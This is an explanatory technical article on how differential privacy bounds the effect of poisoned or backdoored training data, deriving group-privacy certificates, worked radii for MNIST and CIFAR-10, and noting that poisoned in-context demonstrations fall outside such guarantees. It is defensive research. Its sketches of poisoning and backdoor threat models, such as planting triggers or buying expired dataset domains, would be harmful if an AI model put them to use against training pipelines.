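# Does differential privacy certify learned predictors, including in-context learners, against poisoned training data?

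## What do differential privacy, poisoning, certificates and in-context learning mean?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on randomised algorithms that limits how much any single entry in the input data can change the distribution of the output. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to protect the people whose data go into published statistics, and it has since become the standard way to state a privacy guarantee for a trained machine-learning model. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone corrupts part of a model's training data to change what the model does. Differential privacy is relevant to poisoning because it limits an entry's influence whether the entry comes from an honest contributor or an attacker. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used this limit in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* to bound how much an attacker gains by changing a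 fixed number of training items.

### Differential privacy

Take a learning algorithm M that uses random numbers, and a training set D. Running M on D gives a model M(D), and running it again gives a slightly different one, so the object of interest is the distribution of M(D) and not any single result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

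Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, which is the unit of data that the guarantee covers. If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference. At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so an outcome that has a 1% chance after training on D′ has at most a 2.7% chance (plus δ) after training on D. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, so the inequality rules out very little. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, describe δ as the probability that the plain ε guarantee may fail, and prefer it to be smaller than one divided by the number of records. A given algorithm satisfies the inequality for many pairs (ε, δ), and a larger ε allows a smaller δ. The privacy profile is the function that gives the smallest δ that works for each ε.

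The inequality in the definition has to hold for every pair of neighbours, so nobody needs to guess what an attacker's record will look like. The tutorial *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the inequality still holds after any further computation on the output, provided that the computation does not use the protected data again. If the weights of a model are private, then so is the label that the model gives to a particular email. A learner without any randomness cannot satisfy the condition for any δ below 1 unless it ignores its data, because there are two neighbouring datasets on which its outputs are certain to differ.

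Papers define "differing in one record" in different ways. Under the add/remove convention, D′ is D with one record inserted or deleted. Under the replace convention, D′ is D with one record swapped for another, so the size stays the same. A replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so an add/remove guarantee with parameters ε and δ implies a weaker replacement guarantee with parameters 2ε and (1 + e^ε)δ. For example, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 become ε = 2 and δ of roughly 0.000037. This conversion works for any algorithm, but analyzing a particular algorithm can often give a stronger guarantee.

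Most software for private training reports the add/remove ε, so the difference is easy to overlook. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) tested it by swapping single training records for specially crafted ones and trying to tell from the trained model which version it had learned from. The attack could extract more information than the add/remove ε allows, but no more than the replacement ε allows. Flipping the label on an existing record counts as replacing it, so anyone who uses a published ε to judge robustness has to check which convention it follows.

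One must also choose what counts as a record, which may be one labelled image, one text sequence, or everything one user contributed. If a user supplies 200 images and the guarantee covers single images, the 200 together have only a weaker protection called group privacy. Certificates against more than one poisoned record also depend on group privacy.

### How a model learns privately

Stochastic gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of examples, computes the gradient for each one (the direction in the weights that increases the error on that example fastest), and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The algorithm doesn't limit the size of a gradient, so one unusual example can dominate a step.

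DP-SGD, the private version that Abadi and colleagues set out, changes the step as follows.

1. Draw a random batch, including each record independently with some small probability q.
2. Compute the gradient for each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a fixed threshold C, shrink it to length C, and otherwise leave it alone.
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
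5. Divide by the expected batch size B and move the weights against the result, scaled by the learning rate η.

In one line, with gᵢ for the gradient of record i and Z for the noise,

new weights = old weights − (η / B) · [ Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + Z ].

Suppose C = 1 and a mislabelled image produces the gradient (30, 40), whose length is 50. Clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). Adding or removing that image now moves the sum by at most 1, and replacing it moves the sum by at most 2, with the maximum reached when the old and new gradients point in opposite directions. The noise is meant to blur a shift of that size. Ordinary training often uses clipping too, but clipping the batch's average gradient is usually enough there. It is not enough here, because one huge gradient can still determine the average's direction.

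Each step leaks a little information, and an accounting method adds up the leakage over the whole run to get the final (ε, δ). Abadi and colleagues consider a run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. An older composition theorem gives ε ≈ 9.34, while their own accounting method proves a tighter bound of ε ≈ 1.26 for the same algorithm and noise. Since a robustness certificate is calculated from ε and δ, a tighter bound can enlarge the certificate without retraining the model.

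### What a poisoner may do

Poisoning happens before or during training, unlike evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model alone and alters the input at test time. Poisoning is also practical. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, cites a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the dataset still pointed to. In a dataset of 400 million images, that is about 40,000 records.

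A proof of robustness needs an exact list of what the attacker can do. Under the broadest list in common use, the attacker can insert, delete or arbitrarily modify records, up to k changes in total. Ma and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the full training set, the learning algorithm and the distribution of its noise, but not the random numbers the algorithm will draw. Narrower lists cover label-flipping attacks, which change only the labels, and clean-label attacks, which keep the labels correct but perturb the features, for instance by altering the pixels of a photograph, so that the poison is hard to find by inspection.

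Some attackers want the model to do badly overall, and others want it to get one chosen input wrong. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to behave normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker plants the trigger in the training data and later adds it to the test input, so a defence has to handle changes to both.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets four separate limits on the attacker: how many training records may change, how far their features may move, how far their labels may move, and how far the test input may move. Record-level differential privacy by itself addresses only the first. It assumes a corrupted record can be arbitrarily bad, so its guarantee covers subtle perturbations but is no stronger for them. It also doesn't cover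 a trigger in the test input.

### Certificates and smoothed predictions

Many defences look for traces of known attacks, so a new attack can evade them. A certificate is a proof that a given prediction or error cannot change by more than a stated amount under any attack within a stated budget. Certificates differ in which quantity they cover.

Ma and colleagues bound an expected value. They define a quantity that the attacker wants to lower, average it over the learner's random numbers, and prove that k changes to the training data cannot push the average below a certain level. The quantity might be the negative of the model's error on a whole test set. Such a bound could guarantee that a spam filter's expected error rate stays under 12%. That is useful, but it doesn't protect any particular email, since the attacker may use the permitted damage to get that email misclassified.

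A pointwise certificate covers one input. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) calls a learner r-pointwise-certified robust at an input x if no set of r or fewer changes to the training set would change the predicted label for x. The largest r that can be proved is the certified radius at x. This radius varies between inputs, and papers usually report the share of test inputs whose radius is at least a given value.

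A private learner is random, so two training runs on the same data may label x differently, and this definition needs a predicted label that does not depend on a single run. The standard choice is the smoothed prediction, the label that the randomised training procedure produces most often for x. If 870 of 1,000 training runs yield models that mark an email as spam, the smoothed prediction is "spam", with an estimated probability of 87%. (Liu and colleagues also consider a variant that averages the models' scores and picks the class with the highest average.) The name comes from randomised smoothing, a technique first used against evasion, which adds noise to a test image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes the majority label.

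So the certificate applies to the vote over many possible models, not to any single model. In the example, someone who trains and deploys one private model has a 13% chance of getting the minority label even with clean data. In practice, the defender also doesn't know the exact probabilities and estimates them from a finite number of runs, so the certificate holds only with high confidence.

A certificate establishes that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. Stability is useful to a defender who suspects that their data are already corrupt. If the certified radius at x is 20 and the attacker changed at most 20 records, then the clean dataset is within the radius and would have given the same label.

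### In-context learning and its two kinds of training data

The models described so far learn by changing their weights. Large language models can also learn a task from worked examples in the prompt, called demonstrations, while their weights stay fixed. This is in-context learning. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", then presents "chien"; the model continues with "dog". Similarly, given the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and the query 5, a model that has learned to do regression in context should answer 10.

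Garg and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch only on numerical prompts, each built from a newly drawn linear function of 20 variables. On new functions, the trained model predicted about as well as least squares, the optimal method for this problem. It must have used the demonstrations to do this, because recalling a function from training would have been far less accurate. The best match among the roughly 32 million training functions would have left an error of about 0.2, whereas the model's error with 40 demonstrations was below 0.001.

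An in-context learner therefore has two sets of training data. The pretraining prompts determine the weights, and the demonstrations, supplied when someone uses the model, determine which task the fixed weights carry out. *How Private is Your Attention?* (Bonnerjee, Yeon and colleagues, 2025) studies a model simple enough to show the role of each. The model has a single attention layer without the usual nonlinearity, and its prediction reduces to the inner product of two matrices, ŷ = ⟨Γ, Z⟩, where pretraining determines Γ and the demonstrations and query determine Z.

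With one-dimensional inputs, the formula becomes Γ times the query times the average of yᵢxᵢ over the demonstrations. Suppose Γ and the query are both 1, and four demonstrations, with inputs of 1 or −1, follow the rule y = 2x. The average and the prediction are then both 2. If an attacker changes one label from 2 to 42, both become 12. The attack does not change Γ, so training Γ with differential privacy would not have helped, however strong the privacy guarantee.

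Bonnerjee and colleagues prove a guarantee about Γ. They call it "in-context" differential privacy, but its neighbouring datasets are two collections of pretraining prompts that differ in one whole prompt. The record is therefore a pretraining prompt, and the guarantee doesn't cover the demonstrations supplied at use. A corrupted demonstration is a test-time change relative to pretraining, closer to evasion than to poisoning, but it is also a poisoned training example for the task that the model is learning in its prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers of this type, who leave the weights unchanged and replace the features, the label or both in some of the demonstrations.

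*Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Panda et al., 2024) applies differential privacy to the demonstrations given to an existing language model. The guarantee does not cover damage from poisoned text in that model's own training data.

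## How does differential privacy yield a certificate against poisoning?

The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one record, but a poisoner will usually change more than one. A certificate therefore starts from a bound for k changes, which follows from applying the definition k times. The only remaining choice is which set of outcomes to apply the bound to.

### From one changed record to k

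Suppose an attacker turns D into D′ with k changes. Making the changes one at a time gives a chain of datasets D₀ = D, D₁, …, D_k = D′, in which each differs from the next in one record. Pick any set S of outputs, and write Pᵢ for the probability that M(Dᵢ) falls in S. The definition gives P₀ ≤ e^ε P₁ + δ and also P₁ ≤ e^ε P₂ + δ. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

P₀ ≤ e^{2ε} P₂ + δ(1 + e^ε).

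Continuing to the end of the chain gives

P₀ ≤ e^{kε} P_k + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^{(k−1)ε}) = e^{kε} P_k + δ(e^{kε} − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This property is called group privacy. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) states it in this form, with parameters kε and δ(e^{kε} − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for groups of k records. The chain can also be followed from D′ to D, so the inequality holds with D and D′ exchanged.

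The slack grows much faster than k. With ε = 0.1, 39 changes multiply ε by 39 but δ by about 460. A common simplified version of the slack, k·e^{kε}·δ, would multiply δ by about 1,900. *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) corrects several places where the factor k was missing and notes that 1/(e^ε − 1) can replace k, which reduces the multiplier to about 470.

Once the slack reaches 1, the bound gives no guarantee. With δ = 0.00001, this happens at 93 changes for ε = 0.1 and at 13 changes for ε = 1. These figures fit a rule of thumb from *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (Steinke and Steinke, 2025) that an (ε, δ)-private algorithm must withstand on the order of log(1/δ)/ε corruptions.

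If ε uses the add/remove convention, a bound for 39 changes covers only 19 flipped labels, because each flip counts as one removal and one addition. The bound is also somewhat loose, because *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that a single pair (ε, δ) cannot in general describe group privacy exactly. Accounting that tracks the whole privacy profile can certify more from the same training run.

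### A limit on the attacker's gain

Ma and colleagues apply this reasoning to the average of the quantity that the attacker wants to lower. Call that quantity the cost c(θ) of a model θ, and write J(D) for the average cost of M(D). For an attacker who wants the learner to produce a particular model, the cost could be half the squared distance to that model. For one who wants certain test inputs to receive chosen labels, it could be the prediction error measured against those labels. Neither cost is ever negative. Ma and colleagues prove that if the cost is nonnegative and δ = 0, every D′ within k changes of D satisfies

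J(D′) ≥ e^{−kε} J(D).

The proof uses a standard fact: the mean of a nonnegative quantity equals the integral of its tail probabilities, so

J(D) = ∫₀^∞ Pr[c(M(D)) > a] da.

The privacy inequality holds for every set of outputs, including the set of models whose cost exceeds any given level a. So Pr[c(M(D)) > a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[c(M(D₁)) > a], where D₁ is D with one record changed. Integrating both sides over a gives J(D) ≤ e^ε J(D₁), so changing one record cannot lower the expected cost below e^{−ε}J(D). Applying this bound at each step of the chain gives the theorem.

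An attacker who wants to divide the expected cost by τ must therefore change at least ln(τ)/ε records. Halving the expected cost takes at least 7 changes at ε = 0.1, but one might be enough at ε = 1. No number of changes can bring a positive expected cost to zero.

An attacker who only wants to do damage has a negative cost, such as minus the model's error. For such costs, the same proof, applied to the models whose cost is below a threshold a, gives J(D′) ≥ e^{kε}J(D), so k changes to the training data can multiply the expected error by at most e^{kε}. For example, if a spam filter trained at ε = 0.1 has an expected error of 4.4% on clean data, its expected error stays below 12% after any ten changes.

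If δ is positive, the theorem needs an upper limit on the size of the cost. The privacy inequality now has an extra δ at every level a, and the integral of a constant from zero to infinity is infinite. This isn't just a defect of the proof. When one record changes, an event with probability δ may disappear altogether. If δ is 0.00001 and the model costs a billion in that event, the event contributes 10,000 to the expected cost, and the attacker could remove all of it with one change. Ma and colleagues therefore assume that the cost never exceeds some c_max. The integral then stops at c_max, each step along the chain adds a slack of c_max·δ, and the result is

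J(D′) ≥ e^{−kε}(J(D) + s) − s, where s = c_max·δ/(e^ε − 1).

The right-hand side can reach zero. With an expected cost of 0.5, c_max = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, it does so at 86 changes, and beyond that point the theorem no longer rules out complete success for the attacker. For a damage-seeking attacker, the corresponding limit on the expected error is

e^{kε} · (clean error) + c_max·δ(e^{kε} − 1)/(e^ε − 1),

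which is the group-privacy bound with its slack multiplied by c_max. (The last lines of the published proof of this case have a minus sign in the exponent by mistake, but the theorem itself is correct.)

### Certifying one prediction

To protect a single input x, apply group privacy to the set of models that mislabel it, or more exactly, that give it a label other than the current winner. Suppose there are two classes and that training on D produces a model with the winning label for x with probability p. The other label then has probability 1 − p. With δ = 0, k changes can raise that to at most e^{kε}(1 − p), and the original label still wins if this is below one half. So the smoothed prediction survives any k changes if

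e^{kε}(1 − p) < 1/2, or equivalently k < (1/ε) · ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

For p = 0.99, the logarithm is ln 50, or about 3.91. The certified radius is therefore 39 at ε = 0.1, 3 at ε = 1, and 0 at ε = 8. At ε = 8, the certificate covers one changed record only if p is above 0.9998. The table gives the radius for other values of p, including the 87% vote on the spam email in the previous section.

| Probability p of the winning label | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
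|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 62 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9999 | 85 | 8 | 1 |

The radius is inversely proportional to ε but depends only logarithmically on 1 − p. Cutting the share of dissenting models, 1 − p, tenfold adds about 2.3/ε to the radius, which is 23 records at ε = 0.1 and less than one at ε = 8. A smaller ε can also reduce the radius, because it usually requires more noise, which makes the trained models disagree. For example, if halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers p from 0.99 to 0.8, the radius falls from 39 to 18. Xie and colleagues observed this trade-off in federated learning, where many users train a shared model and the record is everything one user contributes. Moderately strong privacy increased the number of malicious users that their certified predictions could tolerate, but very strong privacy reduced it. Their bound on the attacker's expected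 cost, however, always improved with stronger privacy.

A positive δ adds the group-privacy slack to the left-hand side of the condition. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the condition still holds narrowly at radius 39 for p = 0.99 (the left-hand side is 0.499), but the radius for p = 0.9999 drops from 85 to 78. With these parameters, even a unanimous vote can certify at most 85 changes.

The defender must estimate p. Liu and colleagues' procedure trains many private models on the same data and counts their votes on the label of x. It then computes a lower confidence bound on the winning label's probability and an upper confidence bound on the runner-up's. If the lower bound falls below the upper one, the procedure abstains. Otherwise, it searches for the largest number of changes at which the certificate still holds.

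The number of trained models also limits the radius. If 1,000 models all agree on a label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 0.993, which certifies 42 changes at ε = 0.1 and 4 at ε = 1. To certify one change at ε = 8 with the same confidence, the defender would need about 41,000 models that all agree. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) lists having to train many models as a limitation of its certificates, but notes that the defender can train them offline and often in parallel.

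### More than two classes

In a ten-class problem, the winning label may have a probability of only 0.45, so the two-class condition fails before the attacker has done anything. Yet if the runner-up has a probability of 0.05, the winner's lead is large. Liu and colleagues compare the two labels directly. Let p₁ be the winner's probability and p₂ the runner-up's. With δ = 0, k changes can lower the first to no less than e^{−kε}p₁ and raise the second to no more than e^{kε}p₂, so the prediction survives if

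e^{−kε} p₁ > e^{kε} p₂, or equivalently k < ln(p₁/p₂)/(2ε).

At ε = 0.1, this certifies 10 changes in the example. With a positive δ, the condition becomes e^{−kε}(p₁ − δ_k) > e^{kε}p₂ + δ_k, where δ_k is the group-privacy slack after k changes.

This test can be weaker than the two-class condition when the winner has a large majority, because e^{−kε}p₁ is a poor lower bound for a probability close to 1. With p₁ = 0.99, p₂ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it certifies only 22 changes, while the two-class condition certifies 39. Applying group privacy to all the other labels together gives a second lower bound, 1 − e^{kε}(1 − p₁), which is better in such cases.

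The 2026 paper on backdoor attacks proves a condition that uses whichever bound is stronger for each label. Let δ(t) be the privacy profile for k changes, that is, the smallest slack that works with the factor e^t. The prediction survives if

max over t of e^{−t}(p₁ − δ(t)) + max over t of e^{−t}(1 − p₂ − δ(t)) > 1.

The first term is the lowest probability the attacker can give the winner, and the second is the lowest probability the attacker can give all labels other than the runner-up. The maximum includes negative values of t, which give the second kind of lower bound. When p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the two-class condition certifies 16 changes, the condition of Liu and colleagues certifies 14, and this condition certifies 18.

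### A single released model and a triggered input

The same inequality applies to a single trained model released without a vote, but it gives less protection. After k changes, that model gives x a different label with probability at most e^{kε}(1 − p). For p = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this probability is 1% on clean data, at most 2.7% after ten changes, and at most 49% after 39, which is the largest number of changes for which the vote is guaranteed to stay the same.

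The derivation does not use the true label, so the certificate applies equally to correct and incorrect predictions. If 99% of the models trained on clean data would mark a legitimate email as spam, a contributor who adds 39 good records could not be sure of correcting the error.

The derivation holds for any input, including one that contains a backdoor trigger. Suppose the defender receives a photograph x′ with a trigger patch, and the smoothed prediction for x′ has a certified radius of at least k. If k training records were poisoned, training on the clean data would have given x′ the same label, so the poisoned records did not determine it. The defender has to certify x′ itself, because a certificate for the original photograph x does not apply to x′.

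Even then, x and x′ might have different labels. A patch that covers most of a traffic sign could also mislead a model trained on clean data. The 2026 paper on backdoor attacks uses a stricter definition, in which the prediction must stay the same when the attacker both changes up to R training records and moves the test input by up to distance ρ. Private training provides this guarantee only for the changes to the training records.

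### Learners that rarely fail

The same argument applies to any outcome the defender wants to avoid. An output might count as a failure, for example, if an estimated average is further than some tolerance from the true value. If the probability of failure on clean data is β and δ = 0, k corrupted records can raise it to at most e^{kε}β. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, call this a folklore result and trace it to a 2009 paper by Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei. If a learner with ε = 0.1 fails once in a million runs on clean data, 69 corrupted records can raise its failure rate to at most one in a thousand.

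The figure of 69 does not depend on the size of the dataset. It is 0.69% of 10,000 records but only 0.0069% of a million. The field of robust statistics usually asks for more, namely that an estimator survive the corruption of a constant fraction η of its n records. Setting k = ηn, the bound keeps the failure probability below one half only if

β < ½ · e^{−εηn}.

For fixed ε and η, the clean failure probability β must therefore be exponentially small in n. With ε = 1 and 1% of 10,000 records corrupted, β must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. With 100,000 records, it must be below ½ · e^{−1000}.

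Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, derive the same requirement and extend it to positive δ, where the failure probability after corruption is at most e^{εηn}(β + ηnδ). So δ must also be exponentially small, whereas researchers usually choose a δ that shrinks only polynomially with n. They also explain why it doesn't help to run the algorithm r times and take the majority result, which is the usual way to make a randomised algorithm more reliable. This shrinks β to roughly β^{r/2}, but at δ = 0 it also raises the overall privacy parameter to rε. The number of tolerable corruptions, which is about ln(1/β)/ε, therefore falls by about half.

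Some private algorithms do fail rarely enough. Georgiev and Hopkins compare two of their algorithms for estimating a vector of averages in which only s entries are nonzero. The slower algorithm needs a number of records that grows with s² + ln(1/β), so with enough data ln(1/β) can grow in proportion to n, and the fraction of corrupted records it can tolerate does not shrink as s increases. The faster algorithm needs a number that grows with s² · ln(1/β), so the fraction it can tolerate falls in proportion to 1/s².

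*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) points out that a private algorithm must satisfy its guarantee on every dataset, while a robust estimator only has to work when the uncorrupted data are well behaved. Privacy also requires the whole distribution of outputs to stay close when the data change, whereas robustness requires this only of the output itself.

Asi and colleagues nevertheless show how to turn a robust estimator into a private one. Their method samples each output with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of records that would have to change for the robust estimator to produce it. For estimating a single number, they prove that, under mild conditions, the smallest achievable error with privacy parameter ε is within a constant factor of the smallest achievable error when an attacker may corrupt about log(n)/ε records.

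## How many poisoned records have been certified on trained models?

Liu and colleagues report a median certified radius of 127 records on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), 89 on Fashion-MNIST (60,000 images of clothing) and 3 on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs). A later paper found an error in the theorem behind these numbers. To judge how much the error matters, readers need to know how an analysis gets from one changed record to k, because the step described in the previous section, applying a single pair (ε, δ) k times, fails to certify much of the robustness that a private learner has.

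### What a single pair (ε, δ) wastes

Suppose the losing label has a probability of 1% on clean data. The upper bound on this probability rises as the attacker changes more records, and the certificate fails when the bound reaches 50%. A learner satisfies the privacy inequality for many pairs (ε, δ), and the pair that gives the tightest bound changes as the bound rises. Near 1%, that pair has a larger ε and a tiny δ, while near 50% it has a smaller ε and a larger δ. Basic group privacy uses the same pair throughout.

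Gaussian noise makes the loss easy to calculate. Suppose a learner publishes a number with Gaussian noise, and changing one record moves the number by at most μ standard deviations of the noise. Then changing k records moves it by at most kμ. Let z be the output minus its clean-data mean, in standard deviations, so that z has mean 0 on clean data and a mean of up to kμ after the attack.

The outputs that lead to the losing label have a total probability of 1 − p on clean data. In the worst case, they lie where the attack raises the probability density most, which is the far end in the direction of the shift. They are then the outputs with z > Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the attack, their probability is

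Pr[z > Φ⁻¹(p)] = Φ(kμ − Φ⁻¹(p)).

This is below one half exactly when kμ < Φ⁻¹(p), so with two classes the smoothed prediction survives any k changes if

k < Φ⁻¹(p)/μ.

For μ = 0.05 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 46 changes. The same learner satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.16 and δ = 0.00001. Applying that pair repeatedly certifies only 24 changes. Another pair from the same privacy profile, ε = 0.084 and δ = 0.001, certifies 37.

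Liu and colleagues use an intermediate method based on the Rényi divergence. For two distributions with densities p(x) and q(x) and an order α > 1, it is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln ∫ q(x) (p(x)/q(x))^α dx.

If this divergence is at most ρ, then every set S of outputs satisfies P(S) ≤ (e^ρ Q(S))^{(α−1)/α}. The method suits long training runs because the divergences of successive steps add up. The defender can also try many values of α and keep the best certificate. In the Gaussian example, ρ = αk²μ²/2. The table compares the three analyses of that learner.

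| Probability p of the winning label | ε = 0.16, δ = 0.00001 | Rényi | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 8 | 16 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 24 | 37 | 46 |
| 0.999 | 38 | 50 | 61 |
| 0.9999 | 50 | 62 | 74 |

The learner, its noise and its accuracy are the same in every column.

### From one Gaussian to a training run

A step of DP-SGD is more complicated than a single Gaussian, because a poisoned record affects the step only if it is in the batch. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* gives an exact treatment of this for an attacker who adds r₊ records and removes r₋. In units of the clipping threshold, each removed record could have moved the sum of gradients by up to 1 in one direction, and each added record can move it by up to 1 in the opposite direction.

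The worst case for one step is therefore a comparison between two mixtures of Gaussians with standard deviation σ. The Gaussians in the first mixture have mean i, where i is the number of removed records that the batch would have contained. Those in the second have mean −j, where j is the number of added records that the batch contains. Both i and j follow binomial distributions with sampling probability q.

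The analysis then combines thousands of steps. It uses the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities under the two datasets. The losses of successive steps add, so a computer can find the distribution of the total by repeated convolution. That distribution gives the privacy profile, which is used in the previous section's condition for a prediction to survive.

R changes can be divided into additions and removals in R + 1 ways, each with its own profile. *Provable Robustness* checks the condition separately for each division and certifies the prediction if all R + 1 checks succeed. Merging the profiles by taking the largest δ at every ε would be too pessimistic, because the largest δ might come from an attack with only additions at one ε and from an attack with only removals at another, while a real attacker must choose one division. The paper proves that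 the result is tight for DP-SGD in a black-box sense, meaning that an analysis that uses only the sampling rate, the clipping threshold and the noise cannot certify more.

For a rough answer, one can avoid the numerical work. *Provable Robustness* observes that when σ/q is large, a step behaves much like ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/q. One record then shifts a step by q/σ standard deviations, and over T steps the total shift is μ = √T · q/σ. With n training records, batches of B and E passes over the data (epochs), q is B/n and T is E·n/B, so the radius becomes

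k < Φ⁻¹(p) · σ · √(n/(E·B)).

The paper's MNIST models use σ = 3, batches of 128 and 8 epochs, which gives μ ≈ 0.044. If 1,000 such models all predict the same label, the formula certifies that prediction against 56 additions and removals of training records. For CIFAR-10, with the same settings and 50,000 images, μ is about 0.048 and the certified number is 51. The approximation is optimistic by a few per cent at this noise level because it ignores the variation in how many poisoned records enter a batch.

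These runs are far more private than most. At δ = 0.00001, the MNIST setting corresponds to an ε of roughly 0.14, whereas practitioners often use values between 1 and 8. An ordinary private model would probably be certified against far fewer poisoned records.

By the same formula, raising the number of epochs from 8 to 15 reduces the radius from 56 to 41. Quadrupling the dataset, with batch size and everything else fixed, doubles the radius but halves it as a share of the data. At these settings, a dataset of 400 million images would have a radius of about 4,600. This extrapolation is generous because it assumes 1,000 web-scale models that all make the same prediction, yet the attack on LAION-400M through expired domains could have poisoned about 40,000 images, nearly nine times that radius.

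### Radii on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues trained 1,000 private models each on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network. On subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, they trained 500 models with a simple network and 500 with ResNet-18, a larger one. All models used a batch size of 128. The main comparisons use σ = 0.2 for ResNet-18 and σ = 3 for the other networks.

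They measure certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the vote labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On Fashion-MNIST, this share is 52.21% at radius 80, compared with at most 27.23% for the earlier methods they tested. The table gives the median and maximum radius over the test images. The earlier methods in the last row train models on different parts or samples of the data and take a vote.

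| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, (ε, δ) accounting | 35, max. 44 | 23, max. 44 | 0, max. 2 |
| Vote, Rényi accounting | 127, max. 147 | 89, max. 147 | 3, max. 13 |
| Average score, Rényi accounting | 94, max. 193 | 54, max. 184 | 3, max. 17 |
| Best earlier method | 118, max. 125 | 57, max. 80 | 4, max. 8 |

The maximum radius that Liu and colleagues certify is more than twice that of earlier methods on Fashion-MNIST (184 against 80) and CIFAR-10 (17 against 8). They summarise their guarantees as more than twice as large as earlier ones, but the median improves by only 56% on Fashion-MNIST and 8% on MNIST, and it is lower than that of the earlier methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues used the same network for every method, and they note that this changed the earlier methods' relative performance from what the original papers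 had reported.

The radii count added and removed records, so a flipped label counts as two changes, one removal and one addition. A radius of 89 therefore covers 44 flipped labels, or 0.07% of the Fashion-MNIST training set. On CIFAR-10, the median radius of 3 covers one flipped label. With the simpler CIFAR-10 network, the median is 0, so at least half of the test images had no certificate against even one added or removed record.

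Liu and colleagues found that a larger σ extends the radii but lowers the share of test images that the vote labels correctly even without poisoning, which limits how much noise is useful. They also found that harder datasets tolerate less noise, and they recommend searching for the best combination of noise, sampling rate and clipping threshold.

To keep accuracy up, *Provable Robustness* starts from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and then trains it privately on MNIST or CIFAR-10. It also averages each record's gradient over 50 altered copies of the image. It freezes the network's batch-normalisation layers, which would otherwise rescale each image using the other images in the batch and so let one record affect the gradients of others. In the experiments, freezing them gave much better accuracy than the usual replacement for such layers. The certificates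 cover only the private training data. A poisoned ImageNet picture could alter the starting weights, and agreement among any number of models would not reveal it, since they all start from the same weights.

### The disputed theorem

The Rényi rows in the table depend on a theorem that Liu and colleagues proved for DP-SGD. According to the theorem, changing r records has no more effect than changing one record that is sampled with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r instead of q, with the noise still at σ. This higher probability is the chance that at least one of the r records lands in the batch.

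*Provable Robustness* points out that DP-SGD violates the proof's assumption that the sum of gradients moves by at most one clipping threshold when r records differ. Clipping limits each record's gradient separately, so the sum can move by r thresholds if all r records land in the same batch. The paper repairs the theorem by keeping the higher sampling probability and dividing the noise by r.

This repair is valid but very pessimistic. With 50 poisoned records in MNIST and batches of 128, about 10% of batches contain at least one poisoned record, and only about 0.5% contain two or more. The original theorem underestimates the attack in that 0.5%, but the repaired theorem treats each batch in the 10% as if it contained all 50.

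One can see what this does to the radius by applying each analysis to the MNIST setting above, with two classes, 8 epochs and 1,000 unanimous models:

| Analysis | Radius | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi, original theorem | 46 | no |
| Rényi, repaired theorem | 4 | yes |
| Gaussian approximation to the exact profile | 56 | approximately |

Exact accounting thus certifies more than the faulty theorem did, because at σ = 3 the theorem's error inflates the radius by less than the looseness of Rényi accounting reduces it. *Provable Robustness* likewise reports higher certified accuracy from the privacy profile than from Rényi accounting in experiments on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

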